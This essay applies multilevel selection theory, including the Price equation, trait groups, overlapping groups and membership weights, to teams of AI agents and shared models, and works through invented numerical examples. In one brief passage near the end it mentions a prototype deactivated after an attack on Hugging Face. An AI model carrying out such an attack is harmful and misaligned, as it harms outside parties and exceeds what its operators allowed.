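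Because the definition mentions a trait, one individual can have different groups for different traits. Sterelny (1996), in *The Return of the Group*, gives the example of beavers. A beaver warns others of danger by slapping its tail on the water, so its group for that trait is every beaver within earshot. Its group for dam building is the beavers that live behind the same dam, which may be a different set of animals. A beaver that never helps build the dam still belongs to the second group, because the dam affects it as much as it affects the builders.

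Sixteen agents could be arranged in a four-by-four grid, where each row shares a code base and each column shares a compute budget. If an agent writes clear comments, the other three agents in its row benefit. If it avoids wasteful jobs, the other three in its column have more compute left. The relevant group is therefore the row for writing comments and the column for saving compute.

Each agent shares a code base with the other agents in its row and a budget with those in its column. Because it belongs to exactly one row and one column, we can use rows as the groups in the Price equation when we study comments, and columns when we study compute. Looking for a single "real" team to use for both traits would be a mistake. If we measured the effect of saving compute by comparing code bases, we could easily miss the groups in which it matters.

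Gildenhuys objects that the definition includes far too much, such as all the aquatic organisms that affect one another's success at swimming. He also says it doesn't explain why members interact only with one another. Helping spreads in the model because something confines the benefits to the group. In our grid, a permission system could do this by keeping agents out of other rows' code, and changing the permissions would change the groups.

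Sterelny asks why the beavers' fleas aren't in the group, since they gain from a good dam without helping to build it. A hosted search tool that gets more use whenever a team does well raises the same puzzle for AI. It is unclear whether the tool counts as a member under the definition, and even among ordinary teammates it can be hard to test who affects whom.

### Do passing groups have a fitness of their own?

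Everyone in this dispute accepts the arithmetic of the trait-group model. They disagree about whether 29 and 15 measure the fitness of two groups or are only sums of the eight individuals' fitness.

Wilson and Sober took the first view. They called trait groups "vehicles" of selection, a term for things that interact with their surroundings as a unit, as organisms do. In their thought experiment, as Sterelny describes it, crickets cross a pond in pairs by rowing on dead leaves. Two crickets that row well together both arrive sooner. Wilson and Sober therefore count the pair as a vehicle, even if the crickets never meet again.

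The alternative is to treat the group as part of each individual's environment. A cricket with a good partner is then like a plant in good soil. Sterelny reports that the biologist John Maynard Smith regarded trait-group selection as often equivalent to this kind of individual selection, although Maynard Smith also thought that selection for helping relatives could work without any division into groups. Sterelny accepts the equivalence for temporary groups. The fitness of a cricket pair is just the sum of the two crickets' fitness, so it cannot change unless the fitness of at least one cricket changes.

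He adds that "common fate", which Wilson and Sober use to identify vehicles, is a strange idea when applied to some of their own examples. In one, two crickets share a leaf until the end of the trip, when the selfish one casts its partner adrift. The partner may drown, so it is hard to say that the two share a fate.

Sterelny does think some groups are vehicles in their own right. In some insect colonies, the first young queen to hatch kills her sisters. Even if we knew how the killing affected every young queen, we wouldn't know whether it helped the colony, for example by making it more uniform and less prone to internal conflict. The colony's success can vary separately from its members' success. A team of four agents that lasts an afternoon and is scored only by how many copies its members earn has no success separate from theirs.

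Gildenhuys goes further and denies that Sober and Wilson's model contains any group fitness. Their main example has two groups of 100, one with 20% altruists and the other with 80%. Everyone starts with a fitness of 10. Each altruist loses 1 and provides a benefit of 5, shared among the other 99 members. The groups grow to 1,080 and 1,320, and the overall share of altruists rises from 50% to 51.6%. Gildenhuys points out that every step uses the fitness of altruists or non-altruists within one of the groups. The group totals come out at the end and aren't needed to calculate the change in the altruists' share. He also objects that the groups leave no offspring groups, since their members scatter into the pool.

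I find the second objection weaker than the first.

Offspring groups matter for an MLS2 count, but the trait-group model was only presented as an MLS1 count. The first objection is correct about the arithmetic, because we could add up the 24 helpers and 20 non-helpers in our example without calculating the group totals of 29 and 15. But the totals aren't meaningless, because a company can still use them to see which team did better.

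Gildenhuys's discussion also shows that the altruists' success depends heavily on how groups form. Altruists in that example get nothing back from their own acts, so their altruism is strong. They win only because one group has four times as many of them as the other, and groups of 100 drawn at random would almost never differ that much. He suggests that if selection acts on any group-level trait here, that trait is the whole population's tendency to divide so unevenly.

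Kerr and Godfrey-Smith show exactly how the two descriptions are related. The individual description lists the fitness of each type in each kind of group. For Team A, that is 7 for a helper and 8 for a non-helper. The group description lists the team's total output and the helpers' share of it, which for Team A are 29 and 21/29. We can get from the first to the second by adding:

3 × 7 + 1 × 8 = 29, of which 3 × 7 = 21 are helpers

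We can also recover the individual counts by dividing. The three helpers' 21 copies come to 7 each, and the remaining 8 belong to the one non-helper. The same works for any mixed group, so the two descriptions contain the same information. With either one, we also need to know how often each kind of group forms.

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith conclude that biologists should learn to switch between the group and individual descriptions. The group description makes it easy to see that teams with more helpers produce more. The last-member test, which distinguishes weak altruism from strong, is easier to apply with the individual description.

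Sober and Wilson's main worry about the individual description is what they call the averaging fallacy. In our example, the average helper has a fitness of 6 and the average non-helper 5. Someone who saw only those averages might conclude that helping improves the helper's standing and that groups play no part, missing that helpers scored lower than their teammates in both teams. Sterelny agrees that this would be misleading, but replies that an individualist doesn't have to average. They can explain a helper's score of 7 in Team A by both the fitness it gained from having good teammates and the fitness it lost by helping.

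Wilson and Sober also argue that thinking in terms of groups leads biologists to look for selection where they otherwise wouldn't, such as in communities of several species. Sterelny agrees that this is valuable, but thinks it shows that how a population is divided matters, whether or not the groups are vehicles.

The two sides agree more than their argument suggests. Wilson had already accepted in his thesis that kin selection can also explain any trait the model explains, although the model widens the range of situations in which such traits evolve. *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* (2017) describes the theories that once seemed to replace group selection as "different ways of accounting for the same causal processes". So we can speak of group fitness for teams that exist only briefly, as long as we remember that it is a sum over the members.

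### Teams assembled for one task

Suppose a company keeps a pool of agents and each month assigns every agent to one team of four. At the end of the month, it records how well each agent did, makes more copies of the successful ones and returns all the agents and copies to the pool. This is Wilson's model with rounds that last a month. A team's fitness is the number of copies made of its members, even though the team no longer exists when those copies start work.

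The company has to record who was on each team before disbanding it, and consider how it assigns agents. Random assignment will spread helpful habits that benefit the agent enough to justify its own effort, such as writing tests that it uses itself. To spread habits that take more effort than they return to the agent, the company could build teams from several copies of the same agent, or group agents by their past behavior. Gildenhuys mentions experiments in which guppies chose companions based on how those fish had behaved before.

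If an agent works for several teams in turn, the company can still match the agent's results to each team by recording them after each job. Each job can then count as a round. If the company looks only at the monthly total, the whole month becomes one round with several teams in it, and the company can't tell which results came from which team.

Fitness is harder to count when an agent belongs to more than one group at the same time. In the grid of sixteen agents, comments affected only rows and saving compute affected only columns. But suppose an agent runs the full test suite before every change. This helps the other three agents in its row, because they get fewer bugs, and hurts the other three in its column, because it uses up their compute. The trait therefore affects six other agents. If the next agent in the row has the same trait, it also affects six others, but only two of them are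 the same. Wilson allowed for "continuous" trait groups, in which each individual is at the centre of its own group, but *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions* (Godfrey-Smith, 2006) argues that populations made up purely of neighbours aren't properly multilevel.

We can't divide the grid into separate groups that contain all these effects unless we put all sixteen agents into one group. Every agent would then have a single team number again, but there would be no second team to compare it with.

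## Why does belonging to several groups at once break the count?

Godfrey-Smith explains that populations like the grid of sixteen agents can be hard to divide into groups because of the relation that determines which agents belong together.

### Three properties of a relation

To sort a population into separate groups, we need a relation between its members that is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Reflexive means that every member has the relation to itself. Symmetric means that if x has the relation to y, then y has it to x. Transitive means that if x has it to y and y has it to z, then x has it to z.

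"Has the same birthday as" has all three properties, and it sorts people into at most 366 groups with nobody in two of them. Mathematicians call such a relation an equivalence relation, and the groups it produces equivalence classes. "Lives within a mile of" is reflexive and symmetrical but not transitive. You may live within a mile of Ann, and Ann within a mile of Bob, while Bob lives a mile and a half from you, so we can't use this relation to sort a city into neighbourhoods.

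Sorting agents by the first letter of their names would also produce equivalence classes, but they would be useless. Godfrey-Smith therefore requires that the groups reflect some real biological relation between their members. There must also be at least two groups, because otherwise there is nothing to compare. Some of the groups must have more than one member.

For selection, the obvious relation to try is "has its fitness affected by the character of". It works for the two separate teams of four. Each agent's own helping affects its fitness, so the relation is reflexive. Each agent also affects all its teammates and nobody on the other team, so the relation is symmetrical and transitive. Fitness here has to mean the number of copies an agent leaves. If it meant the agent's share of all copies, every agent would affect every other, because an agent's share falls whenever another agent does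 well.

### Neighbours without borders

Godfrey-Smith's counterexample is a population on a lattice, a grid in which each individual affects only the four neighbors whose squares share an edge with its own. To keep the comparison with Wilson's trait groups fair, he makes the lattice last only one round too, after which all the offspring mix. The main difference is that the lattice has no group boundaries.

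On the lattice, the relation "has its fitness affected by the character of" is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. An individual affects the fitness of its neighbour to the east, and that neighbour affects the fitness of the next individual to the east, but the first does not affect the third.

If we put two individuals in the same group whenever a chain of neighbours connects them, the relation is transitive. But a chain connects every square on the lattice to every other, so the whole population becomes one group, with no other group to compete against.

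The other repair gives each individual its own cross-shaped group, made up of that individual and its four neighbours. There are then as many groups as individuals. Each individual belongs to five groups, once at the centre and four times on an arm, so everyone's fitness counts five times.

Individuals also interact with others outside their cross-shaped groups. Each individual has four neighbours and belongs to five crosses, one centred on itself and one centred on each neighbour. In a neighbour's cross, the individual interacts only with the neighbour at the centre, and its other three neighbours are outside the group. So in four of its five groups, three quarters of the interactions that affect its fitness are with outsiders.

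Suppose an agent's fitness is 2, plus 2 for each helper among its four neighbours, minus 1 if it is a helper itself. In a cross with a non-helper at the centre and a helper on each arm, the non-helper has a fitness of 10. Each helper gains nothing from the centre, so its fitness depends on its three neighbours outside the cross. If the outsiders are all non-helpers, each helper has a fitness of 1 and the cross totals 14. If they are all helpers, each helper has a fitness of 7 and the cross totals 38. Because the total for the same five agents depends on their neighbours outside the cross, it is odd to call either total the fitness of the group.

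Everyone is counted five times, but because everyone is counted equally often, the average of the crosses' averages is still the average of the population, and the two parts of the Price equation still add up to the right total. Godfrey-Smith allows that a formal description in terms of crosses may be possible, but he objects that it would be highly artificial and would give up the idea of a population divided into competing groups. In 2006, he knew of nobody who had calculated selection on a lattice this way. Biologists often described their results in terms of group selection but did the calculations with individuals.

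He concludes that an MLS1 account needs groups that are equivalence classes, or something close to them. Such groups aren't enough to prove that selection is acting at two levels, but without them there is no second level to describe. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith had recommended switching between the group and individual descriptions, but on a lattice only the individual one is available.

### One model in two teams

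The smallest AI version has three members. Model m works with agent a on one team and agent b on another, so the teams are {a, m} and {m, b}. Agent a affects m, and m affects b, but a and b never interact, so the relation isn't transitive, just as on the lattice.

Here the arithmetic goes wrong because m is in both teams and is counted twice, while a and b are counted once. Suppose a leaves 2 copies, m leaves 6 and b leaves 1. That is 9 copies in all, but the team totals are 8 (a and m) and 7 (m and b), which add up to 15. The real share of m rises from one third to two thirds. Adding the teams together gives four members, two of them m, so its share appears to rise from one half to 12 out of 15, or 80%.

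Following chains of influence doesn't help either. Suppose each of the ten products has three agents of its own plus the shared coding model. An agent in the first product affects the model's success, and the model affects the agents in the tenth product, so a chain puts all 31 members in one group. If there were a hundred such products and 90 of them used the model, those 90 would form a single group of 271 members. Any agent that worked for both one of those 90 products and one of the other ten would bring the second product into the group too.

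If we count instances rather than weights, only things like a hosted tool or a shared store of notes still link the products.

Chains can also join most teams even if no agent serves on many teams. Suppose a large company has teams of four, some agents serve on two teams, and all assignments are random. A shared agent's second team has three other places. Once more than a third of all places belong to agents with a second team, each team leads on average to more than one new team, and the chain can grow until it includes a large part of the company. That happens when just over one agent in five has a second team, and agents with only one team can end up in the same group.

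Symmetry can also fail, as Godfrey-Smith notes, citing a companion paper from 2008. Suppose a company keeps a search tool running whether or not anybody does well with it. The tool affects the fitness of every agent that relies on it, but none of those agents affects the tool's fitness. The group that affects the tool would then differ from the group the tool affects.

### Wilson's case for groups without edges

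Wilson readily speaks of groups on a lattice, and the crosses match the "continuous" trait groups in his 1980 book. In *Master Class*, a conversation with the philosopher Jonathan Birch, he explains why he defines groups so broadly. Biologists turned to group selection to explain how a trait could spread when its carriers did worse than those around them, and that puzzle doesn't depend on boundaries. He adds that the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards had already described populations without sharp edges, and that theorists preferred separate groups because the mathematics was easier.

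The puzzle arises on the lattice, where a helper scores 1 less than a non-helper with the same neighbours. Wilson's solution is that groups with more helpers do better collectively than groups with fewer, but it is hard to compare groups whose results depend so much on outsiders. The crosses that totalled 14 and 38 had the same number of helpers.

Birch tells Wilson that such a broad definition would count two organisms that meet only once as a group. He would rather keep the term "group selection" for populations with stable, lasting and well-bounded groups. He uses G for the degree to which a population has such groups, and K for the degree of genetic relatedness between social partners. Birch (2017), in *Kin Selection, Group Selection, and the Varieties of Population Structure*, treats kin selection and group selection as large, overlapping regions of a space defined by K and G. Group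 structure is therefore a matter of degree, and a population doesn't have to pass or fail a test for it. Birch (2019), in *Are kin and group selection rivals or friends?*, credits Hamilton with seeing that the mathematical equivalence of the two theories hides some important biological differences.

If we apply these measures to AI, copies of one model scattered across many brief, overlapping teams would have a high K and a low G. Selection among them would look much more like kin selection than group selection.

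How much the dispute matters depends on what we want to know. To understand why a helpful habit is spreading, we can use Wilson's groups as a reminder that agents mostly affect those nearby. A company that wants to know which of its teams to copy needs groups with separate results, so Godfrey-Smith's condition is the better guide there.

### How much overlap is too much?

Godfrey-Smith accepts groups that overlap somewhat, provided that their boundaries are reasonably clear and their members strongly affect one another. To use the Price equation on such groups, he says, we have to "clean up" the partition into groups by supposing that there is no overlap. He gives no figure for how much overlap is acceptable.

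Two measurements would make the question easier to answer. Both are suggestions made here, not established tests.

The first is the average number of groups per member, which is the number of places on all the teams divided by the number of members. The second is the share of fitness-affecting interactions that stay inside a group. For each place on a team, we list the other members that affect the member who holds it and calculate the fraction of them who are on that team. We then average this fraction over all the places.

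| Arrangement | Groups per member | Share of interactions inside the group |
|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | 1 | 100% |
| Teams of four, with one agent in five on two teams | 1.2 | 83% |
| Ten products, each with three agents of its own and the same coding model | 1.29 | 78% |
| {a, m} and {m, b} | 1.33 | 75% |
| Four-by-four grid, with rows and columns as teams | 2 | 50% |
| Lattice, with cross-shaped groups | 5 | 40% |

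The second row describes the same company, where chains were about to join a large part of the workforce, and assumes that an agent's two teams share no other member. Even so, 83% of the interactions stay inside a team. Chains are therefore a poor guide to how much teams overlap, because one weak link joins two teams as completely as a hundred strong ones.

We need both measurements because it is easy to make the first look good. If we counted only the rows of the four-by-four grid as teams, every agent would belong to exactly one team. But running the full test suite would still affect as many agents outside the row as inside it, so the second measurement would still be 50%.

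The averages can also hide a problem with one member. The ten products look fairly well separated at 78%, but only 10% of the coding model's interactions are inside any one product. If the model does a large part of the work, the average overstates how separate the products are, so the most widely shared members are worth checking individually.

All the figures in the table weight interactions equally, but it would be better to give more weight to those with a larger effect on fitness. To estimate an effect, a company could replace one agent with a standard substitute and measure how much everyone else's results change. With enough trials, it would learn which agents an organization chart wrongly separates or groups together.

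No single cut-off will suit every purpose, but we can check whether the overlap changes the result. We can assign each shared member entirely to one of its teams, do the calculation, then repeat it with the member assigned to another team. If the teams stay in the same order, the overlap probably doesn't matter for that comparison.

For example, suppose a ninth agent joins the original two teams of four as a reviewer for both. It leaves 5 copies, and the other eight agents leave as many as before. If we assign the reviewer to Team A, Team A averages 6.8 copies per agent and Team B averages 3.75. If we assign it to Team B, the averages are 7.25 and 4, so Team A is ahead either way.

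The teams {a, m} and {m, b} fail this check because which team is fitter depends on where we assign the shared model, m. Assigning m to the first team gives averages of 4 and 1, while assigning it to the second gives 2 and 3.5.

A company can also reduce the overlap. *Selection*, an overview of the units and levels at which selection acts, notes that groups needn't be physically separate, but that selection between them is most effective when spatial structure forces members to interact within their group. For software, separate memory stores and limited permissions could have the same effect. If each product had its own copy of a search tool, the tool's interactions would stay within that product, but the company would have to run ten tools instead of one.

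### Cooperation on a network

Godfrey-Smith's argument is about how we describe selection, and it doesn't rule out helping evolving on a lattice. Helping lowers an agent's own fitness there, because under the fitness rule helpers get no benefit from their own work. If the agents are placed at random, helpers and non-helpers have equally helpful neighbours on average, so the average fitness of helpers is 1 lower and helping declines.

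Now suppose we place the agents side by side in pairs of copies. Each helper then has a helper as one of its four neighbours, and each non-helper has a non-helper. The other three neighbours are a random mix. The average helper therefore has one more helpful neighbour than the average non-helper, which is worth 2. It loses 1 by helping, so it is still 1 ahead, and helping spreads. The pairs aren't groups of the kind Godfrey-Smith requires, because three of each agent's four neighbours are outside its pair.

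As in the teams built from pairs of copies, helpers meet one another more often than they would by chance. Godfrey-Smith points out that this correlation can exist without groups, although people often treat it as part of group selection. He finds the same point in Hamilton's 1975 paper. The model in *Selection in ephemeral networks* covers both separate groups and networks without boundaries. When interactions aren't random and fitness doesn't rise in a straight line with the number of altruists, altruists and selfish types can coexist stably. There can also be two stable outcomes, and which one the population reaches depends on the starting mix.

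On networks that stay the same from one generation to the next, cooperators can form clusters. In *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks*, Su, McAvoy and Plotkin (2023) describe such clusters as a key way for cooperation to survive, because a cooperator's neighbours are likely to cooperate in return. They also note that most real interactions are brief and that outside forces often rearrange them. A company that reassigns its agents every week may break up clusters before they do much to help cooperation survive.

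Clusters have a disadvantage of their own when offspring stay close to their parents. In Wilson's example, plants drop their seeds nearby, so a patch of altruists produces many seeds, but most land in the same patch and compete for space. This competition can cancel out the altruists' advantage. Our lattice avoids this because all the copies mix before taking new places. A company could recreate the problem if it deployed every new copy of a helpful agent in the same product as the original, and that product had a fixed amount of work to share.

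The argument also doesn't rule out other ways of counting. Godfrey-Smith's condition applies to MLS1, so a firm that copies whole teams can still count the copies. Doekes and Hermsen have a formula for overlapping environments. Contextual analysis, which relates each individual's fitness to its own trait and its neighbours' traits, doesn't require a partition.

But for the ten products, the facts about who affects whom don't determine a single correct partition. One analyst might assign the coding model to the product that uses it most, and another to the product that pays most for it. Both could calculate correctly and still disagree about which product is the fittest.

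## Can a member's success be divided among its groups?

The analysts could divide the coding model among all ten products instead of assigning it to one. If a product accounts for 30% of the model's work, they would count 30% of the model among that product's members and credit the product with 30% of the copies the model leaves.

These fractions are membership weights. Each member's weights sum to one, so a shared member counts once, however many teams it works for. In the earlier teams {a, m} and {m, b}, counting all of m's copies in both teams gave a total of 15 instead of 9. If each team counts half of m's copies, the team totals are 5 and 4, which add up to 9.

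### The Price equation with weights

Suppose there are N members, and let sₖᵢ be the weight of member k in team i. A team's size is the sum of the weights in it, so a team with two members of its own and half of a third has a size of 2.5. Its average fitness and average trait count each member in proportion to its weight:

nᵢ = Σₖ sₖᵢ

Wᵢ = Σₖ sₖᵢwₖ / nᵢ

Zᵢ = Σₖ sₖᵢzₖ / nᵢ

The symbol Σₖ means adding up over all members. If copies are exact, the Price equation becomes:

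w̄ Δz̄ = Σᵢ (nᵢ/N)(Wᵢ − w̄)(Zᵢ − z̄) + Σᵢ (nᵢ/N) Covᵢ(w, z)

The first sum is the between-team part, in which larger teams count for more. The second sum is the within-team part, where Covᵢ is the covariance of fitness and trait inside team i, again with each member counted in proportion to its weight. If every weight is 0 or 1, the equation reduces to the ordinary two-level equation.

We can see why the two parts always add up to the right total by drawing a member at random and then drawing one of its teams, each with a probability equal to the member's weight in that team. If the coding model has a weight of 0.3 in some product, then whenever we draw the model, we have a 30% chance of picking that product.

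Each draw ends with exactly one team, so the draws can be sorted into separate groups by team even though the teams share members. A fraction nᵢ/N of the draws end with team i, and Wᵢ and Zᵢ are the average fitness and trait of the members in those draws. For any data sorted into separate groups, the overall covariance equals the covariance of the group averages plus the average covariance within the groups, which are the two parts of the equation. Picking a team after drawing a member doesn't change the member, so the overall covariance is still the ordinary Cov(w, z).

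The algebra is also short:

within part = (1/N) Σₖ wₖzₖ − Σᵢ (nᵢ/N) WᵢZᵢ

between part = Σᵢ (nᵢ/N) WᵢZᵢ − w̄z̄

Adding the two lines cancels the terms with WᵢZᵢ and leaves the average of wz minus the product of the averages, which is Cov(w, z). The first line holds only if each member's weights sum to one, because otherwise the member's wz would count too much or too little in the sum.

### Five agents in two teams

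An invented example shows which results depend on the weights. Team A has a helper that leaves 3 copies and a non-helper that leaves 5. Team B has a helper that leaves 1 copy and a non-helper that leaves 3. A fifth agent, a helper that leaves 4 copies, works for both teams.

The five agents leave 16 copies, of which 8 are helpers, so the helpers' share falls from 60% to 50%. The covariance of fitness and trait is −0.32. If both teams count the shared agent in full, the calculation wrongly gives six agents, 20 copies, a covariance of about −0.22, and a fall in the helpers' share from 67% to 60%.

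Weights restore the correct total, wherever we put the shared agent:

| Where the shared agent counts | Average fitness, A and B | Share of helpers, A and B | Between part | Within part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely in A | 4 and 2 | 67% and 50% | +0.08 | −0.40 | −0.32 |
| Half in each | 4 and 2.4 | 60% and 60% | 0 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Entirely in B | 4 and 2.67 | 50% and 67% | −0.05 | −0.27 | −0.32 |
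| Fully in both | 4 and 2.67 | 67% and 67% | 0 | −0.22 | −0.22 |

But the between-team part can be positive, zero or negative, and whether selection between these teams favours helping depends entirely on the weights. With a weight of s in Team A, the between-team part is 4(2s − 1) / [25(3 − s)], which rises steadily from −0.05 to +0.08 as s goes from 0 to 1.

Team A has the higher average fitness in every row, so moving the shared member doesn't change the teams' ranking. The sign of the between-team part still flips, because moving a helper changes which team has more helpers. Anyone who wants to explain why a trait is spreading should therefore check how moving the shared member affects both the ranking and the between-team part.

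The choice between total and average output matters here too. By total output, Team A leads 12 copies to 4 if it gets the whole shared agent and 10 to 6 if the teams split it. If Team B gets the whole agent, the teams tie at 8.

The within-team part is negative for every possible weight, so we can be confident that helpers do worse than their teammates. Without a reason to prefer some weights, we can say only that selection between the teams lies between −0.05 and +0.08.

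### Overlapping circles in space

Doekes and Hermsen (2024), in *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*, apply the same idea to organisms spread over a landscape. Their groups are circles of a chosen radius r, one centred on every point in space. Each organism belongs to the infinitely many circles whose centres are within r of it.

They start from S, the covariance between a trait and relative fitness, which is fitness divided by the population's mean. For any radius, they show that

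S = S_local(r) + S_interlocal(r)

S_local is the average covariance between trait and fitness within circles. S_interlocal is the covariance between average trait and average fitness across circles. Circles with more members get more weight, just as larger teams do.

Doekes and Hermsen divide each organism evenly among the infinitely many circles it belongs to, so its shares add up to one and it counts only once. We can describe this as another two-step draw, in which we pick an organism at random and then a random point within r of it. The circle centred on that point is the organism's group for that draw.

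If the circles are tiny, each contains at most one organism, so nothing can vary inside them and all selection is between circles. Huge circles all look alike, so all selection is inside them. Doekes and Hermsen calculate the split for many radii in between, and the rate at which S_local changes with the radius shows how much each distance contributes to selection.

They tried this on a simulation from *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* (Hermsen, 2022). In it, organisms move slowly, reproduce, die and compete for resources. Altruists give up some of their own reproduction to speed up that of their neighbours. An organism with an altruism level of 0.05, for example, loses 5% of its reproduction rate. Competition reaches four times as far as altruism.

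All the organisms start with no altruism, but the average level rises and then settles. The organisms also gather into colonies without being programmed to. If the program shuffles their positions at every step, altruism never evolves.

Over the first 3,200 generations, selection across the whole population favoured altruism, but selection within small circles opposed it. S_local was negative for circles up to about the range of competition, which is also roughly half the distance between neighbouring colonies. A circle that size mostly contains members of one colony. Selection between circles favoured altruism strongly enough to outweigh the selection against it within them, because places with little altruism also had low average fitness.

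The distances that worked against altruism were less than about half the range of altruism. Organisms that close together receive nearly the same help, so the one that gives less does better. At larger distances, the amount of help varies from place to place, even inside a single colony, and altruists tend to be where there is more help.

Hermsen's original study treated the colonies as separate groups, using software to follow them as they died out or split in two. It also found that selection inside colonies worked against altruism and selection among colonies favoured it, since altruistic colonies lasted longer and split more often. But using one average per colony hides the variation inside each colony that the circles revealed.

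### Do we still need separate groups?

Doekes and Hermsen also simulated a disease on a lattice. The infection followed patches of healthy hosts that formed, moved and broke up, so there were no lasting groups to count. Selection within circles of every size on the lattice favoured strains that spread faster, while selection between circles favoured strains that spread more slowly, because fast strains soon ran out of healthy hosts nearby.

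So a two-part split can be calculated even when groups overlap. But Godfrey-Smith's objection to cross-shaped groups, that they don't compete with one another, also applies to the circles. Two circles whose centres are very close together contain almost the same organisms, so it makes little sense to say that one is outcompeting the other.

Doekes and Hermsen call their method multiscale rather than multilevel. They say the multilevel version requires distinct groups that don't overlap and is meaningful only if those groups are real clusters of interaction. They describe selection among local environments, which are places, so their description doesn't imply that a circle has descendants.

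They also write that their split is "not the only, nor the only correct way" to divide selection. Alternatives include contextual analysis and inclusive fitness, which separates a behaviour's effect on the individual from its effect on the individual's relatives. Lehtonen points out in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory* that kin selection and group selection can both start from the Price equation. The equation therefore doesn't determine which description to use, and the example of the five agents shows that it doesn't determine which weights to use either.

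That choice is easier to make for organisms than for AI teams because every organism has a position in space. If we don't know which radius is best, we can plot the results for every radius and see where they change. Products that share a coding model have no distance between them, so the weights have to come from something else.

### What could set the weights?

Researchers who study schools face a similar problem, because one student often has several teachers. Leckie (2019), in *Multiple membership multilevel models*, gives the example of a student who has two lessons a week with one teacher and three with another. The teachers are given weights of 0.4 and 0.6, which a statistical model uses to combine their effects on the student's results.

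For AI, the nearest equivalent to lesson time is running time, but the company could also count the requests each team sends to the agent or the revenue each team earns with its help. Suppose the shared agent in the example spends three quarters of its running time on long jobs for Team A, but three quarters of the requests it receives are short questions from Team B. The two teams earn the same revenue from its work.

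| Basis for the weights | Weight in A | Weight in B | Between part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.036 |
| Revenue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Calls | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.029 |

Each basis can also mislead. Running time gives more weight to a team whose jobs are slow, even if those jobs achieve little. A team can raise its number of calls by splitting one request into ten. Revenue depends on prices, so a product that doubles its price and keeps its customers is assigned a larger share of the model without using it more.

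A member's success is probably best divided according to whatever leads people to make more copies of it. If a company starts new instances when the existing ones are busy, running time is a sensible choice. If it expands whatever earns the most, revenue is better.

People may split members equally when they have no good reason for any particular weights. *Advanced Bayesian Multilevel Modeling with the R Package brms* (2017), a guide to a statistics package, works through made-up data on 1,000 students, a tenth of whom change schools. The package gives a student's schools equal weights unless the user enters others. For the five agents, equal weights happen to be the ones that eliminate selection between the teams, so a default setting can decide the result.

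Leckie recommends trying several sets of weights. In *Assessment of Multiple Membership Multilevel Models*, Durrant, Vassallo and Smith simulated survey data in which some people changed interviewer between rounds, then analysed the data with nine sets of weights for the two interviewers, from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9. All nine gave good estimates of how much interviewers differ when few people had changed interviewer, but equal weights often gave poor estimates when many had changed and one interviewer really mattered far more than the other.

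Durrant and colleagues also tested whether a standard measure of model fit could identify the right weights. The best-scoring set was usually the right one or close to it, but they warn against reading its weights as exact proportions.

That method works because a statistical model with the wrong weights usually predicts people's responses less well. The weighted Price equation makes no predictions and gives −0.32 with any weights, so we can't compare weights by how well they fit. A company could still use a model like Leckie's to estimate how much each team affects a shared agent's results, then use the estimates as a guide to the weights, but it would need many shared agents and considerable variation among them.

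Other researchers use the data to shape the weights from the start. In *A Multilevel Model for Coalition Governments*, Rosche (2026) studies political parties, many of which take part in several governments. bml's *Model Structure*, a guide to a software package for such data, explains how to estimate how members' effects combine into a group's result instead of fixing this in advance. This method and Shapley values, which divide a team's result among its members, can help estimate how much each party or agent contributes to a team, but they don't measure how much of an agent belongs to each team.

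### Recording where each copy came from

If we use only weights, we assume that a shared member does equally well in all its teams. In the example, each half of the shared agent has a fitness of 4, even if nearly all the demand for new copies came from Team A. A log of why each copy was made would let us drop this assumption.

Suppose the log records that Team A's work led to 3 of the shared agent's 4 copies and Team B's work led to 1. Adding these to the copies from each team's own agents gives 11 for Team A and 5 for Team B. The totals add up to 16, and calculating them doesn't require membership weights.

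We still need weights for the averages, because they determine each team's size. If the shared agent runs for equal time in both teams, each team has a size of 2.5. Team A then averages 4.4 copies per agent, up from 4 without the log, and Team B averages 2, down from 2.4. The Price equation still balances if we give the shared agent a separate fitness in each team, equal to its copies from that team divided by its weight there. Its fitness is then 6 in Team A and 2 in Team B, which averages to 4.

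The between-team part is still zero, because helpers make up 60% of every team. The log records where the copies came from, but not how much of a helper each team had.

A log like this is easiest to imagine for running instances. Whenever a queue of requests grows too long, the system starts another copy and records which team's queue it was. This record can be misleading, because Team A may have filled the queue only because Team B was already using most of the available instances. In that case both teams caused the new copy, and the company needs a rule for dividing the credit, such as in proportion to each team's usage at the time.

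If part of the log is missing, a company could adapt an approach that Leckie describes for school records. When researchers know that a student attended one school but not which one, they can use the student's address to estimate the probability of each local school and enter the probabilities as weights. The company could similarly use the time of day or the type of task to estimate which team sent an unlabelled request. A weight of 0.7 for Team A would then mean that the request probably came from Team A, not that the two teams shared it.

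### Decisions about the whole model

Copies of a running agent are easy to divide among its groups because each copy can have its own cause. A developer deciding whether to renew a model makes one decision for all ten products, and the model either gets a successor or doesn't.

Suppose a developer will train a successor to the coding model if the model earns at least $100 million a year, and each of the ten products brings in $11 million. The model earns $110 million, so it gets a successor. If any one product had been missing, the model would have earned only $99 million and would not have gotten one. Each product could therefore be credited with the whole successor, but the credits would then add up to ten successors when there is only one.

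Now suppose each product brings in $12 million. The model earns $120 million, and would still have earned $108 million if any one product had been missing. No single product made a difference, so the claims add up to zero.

Equal weights give every product a tenth of a successor in both cases. The shares add up to one successor, but a tenth of a successor doesn't correspond to anything real, and equal weights hide the difference between ten products that could each have ended the model and ten that couldn't. A better log wouldn't help, because the developer compared the total with a threshold and made no separate decision about each product that a log could record.

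Dividing the result would make more sense if the chance of renewal rose steadily with revenue. If every extra $10 million raised the chance by five percentage points, each product's contribution would be the same whatever the others earned, and the contributions could be added together. If there is a threshold, a product's effect depends on how much the other nine earn.

The same problem arises with losses, such as when a model is retired. When OpenAI deactivated its prototype after the attack on Hugging Face, it also deactivated the copies that had taken no part in the attack. An analyst could assign a fraction of the loss to each run, but every run lost the whole model.

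For a decision of this kind, it is better to treat the model as one member of a population of models and compare it with the others. The products are then part of the circumstances in which it succeeded or failed, and the comparison needs no weights.

### When members aren't comparable

So far, every member has been an agent, and a copy of one agent has counted the same as a copy of any other. But an AI team might consist of a model, a search tool and a prompt (written instructions for the model). Suppose that over a year the model leads to one successor, users install the tool 40,000 more times, and other teams copy the prompt 300 times. The team's total is 40,301 copies, almost all of them tool installations.

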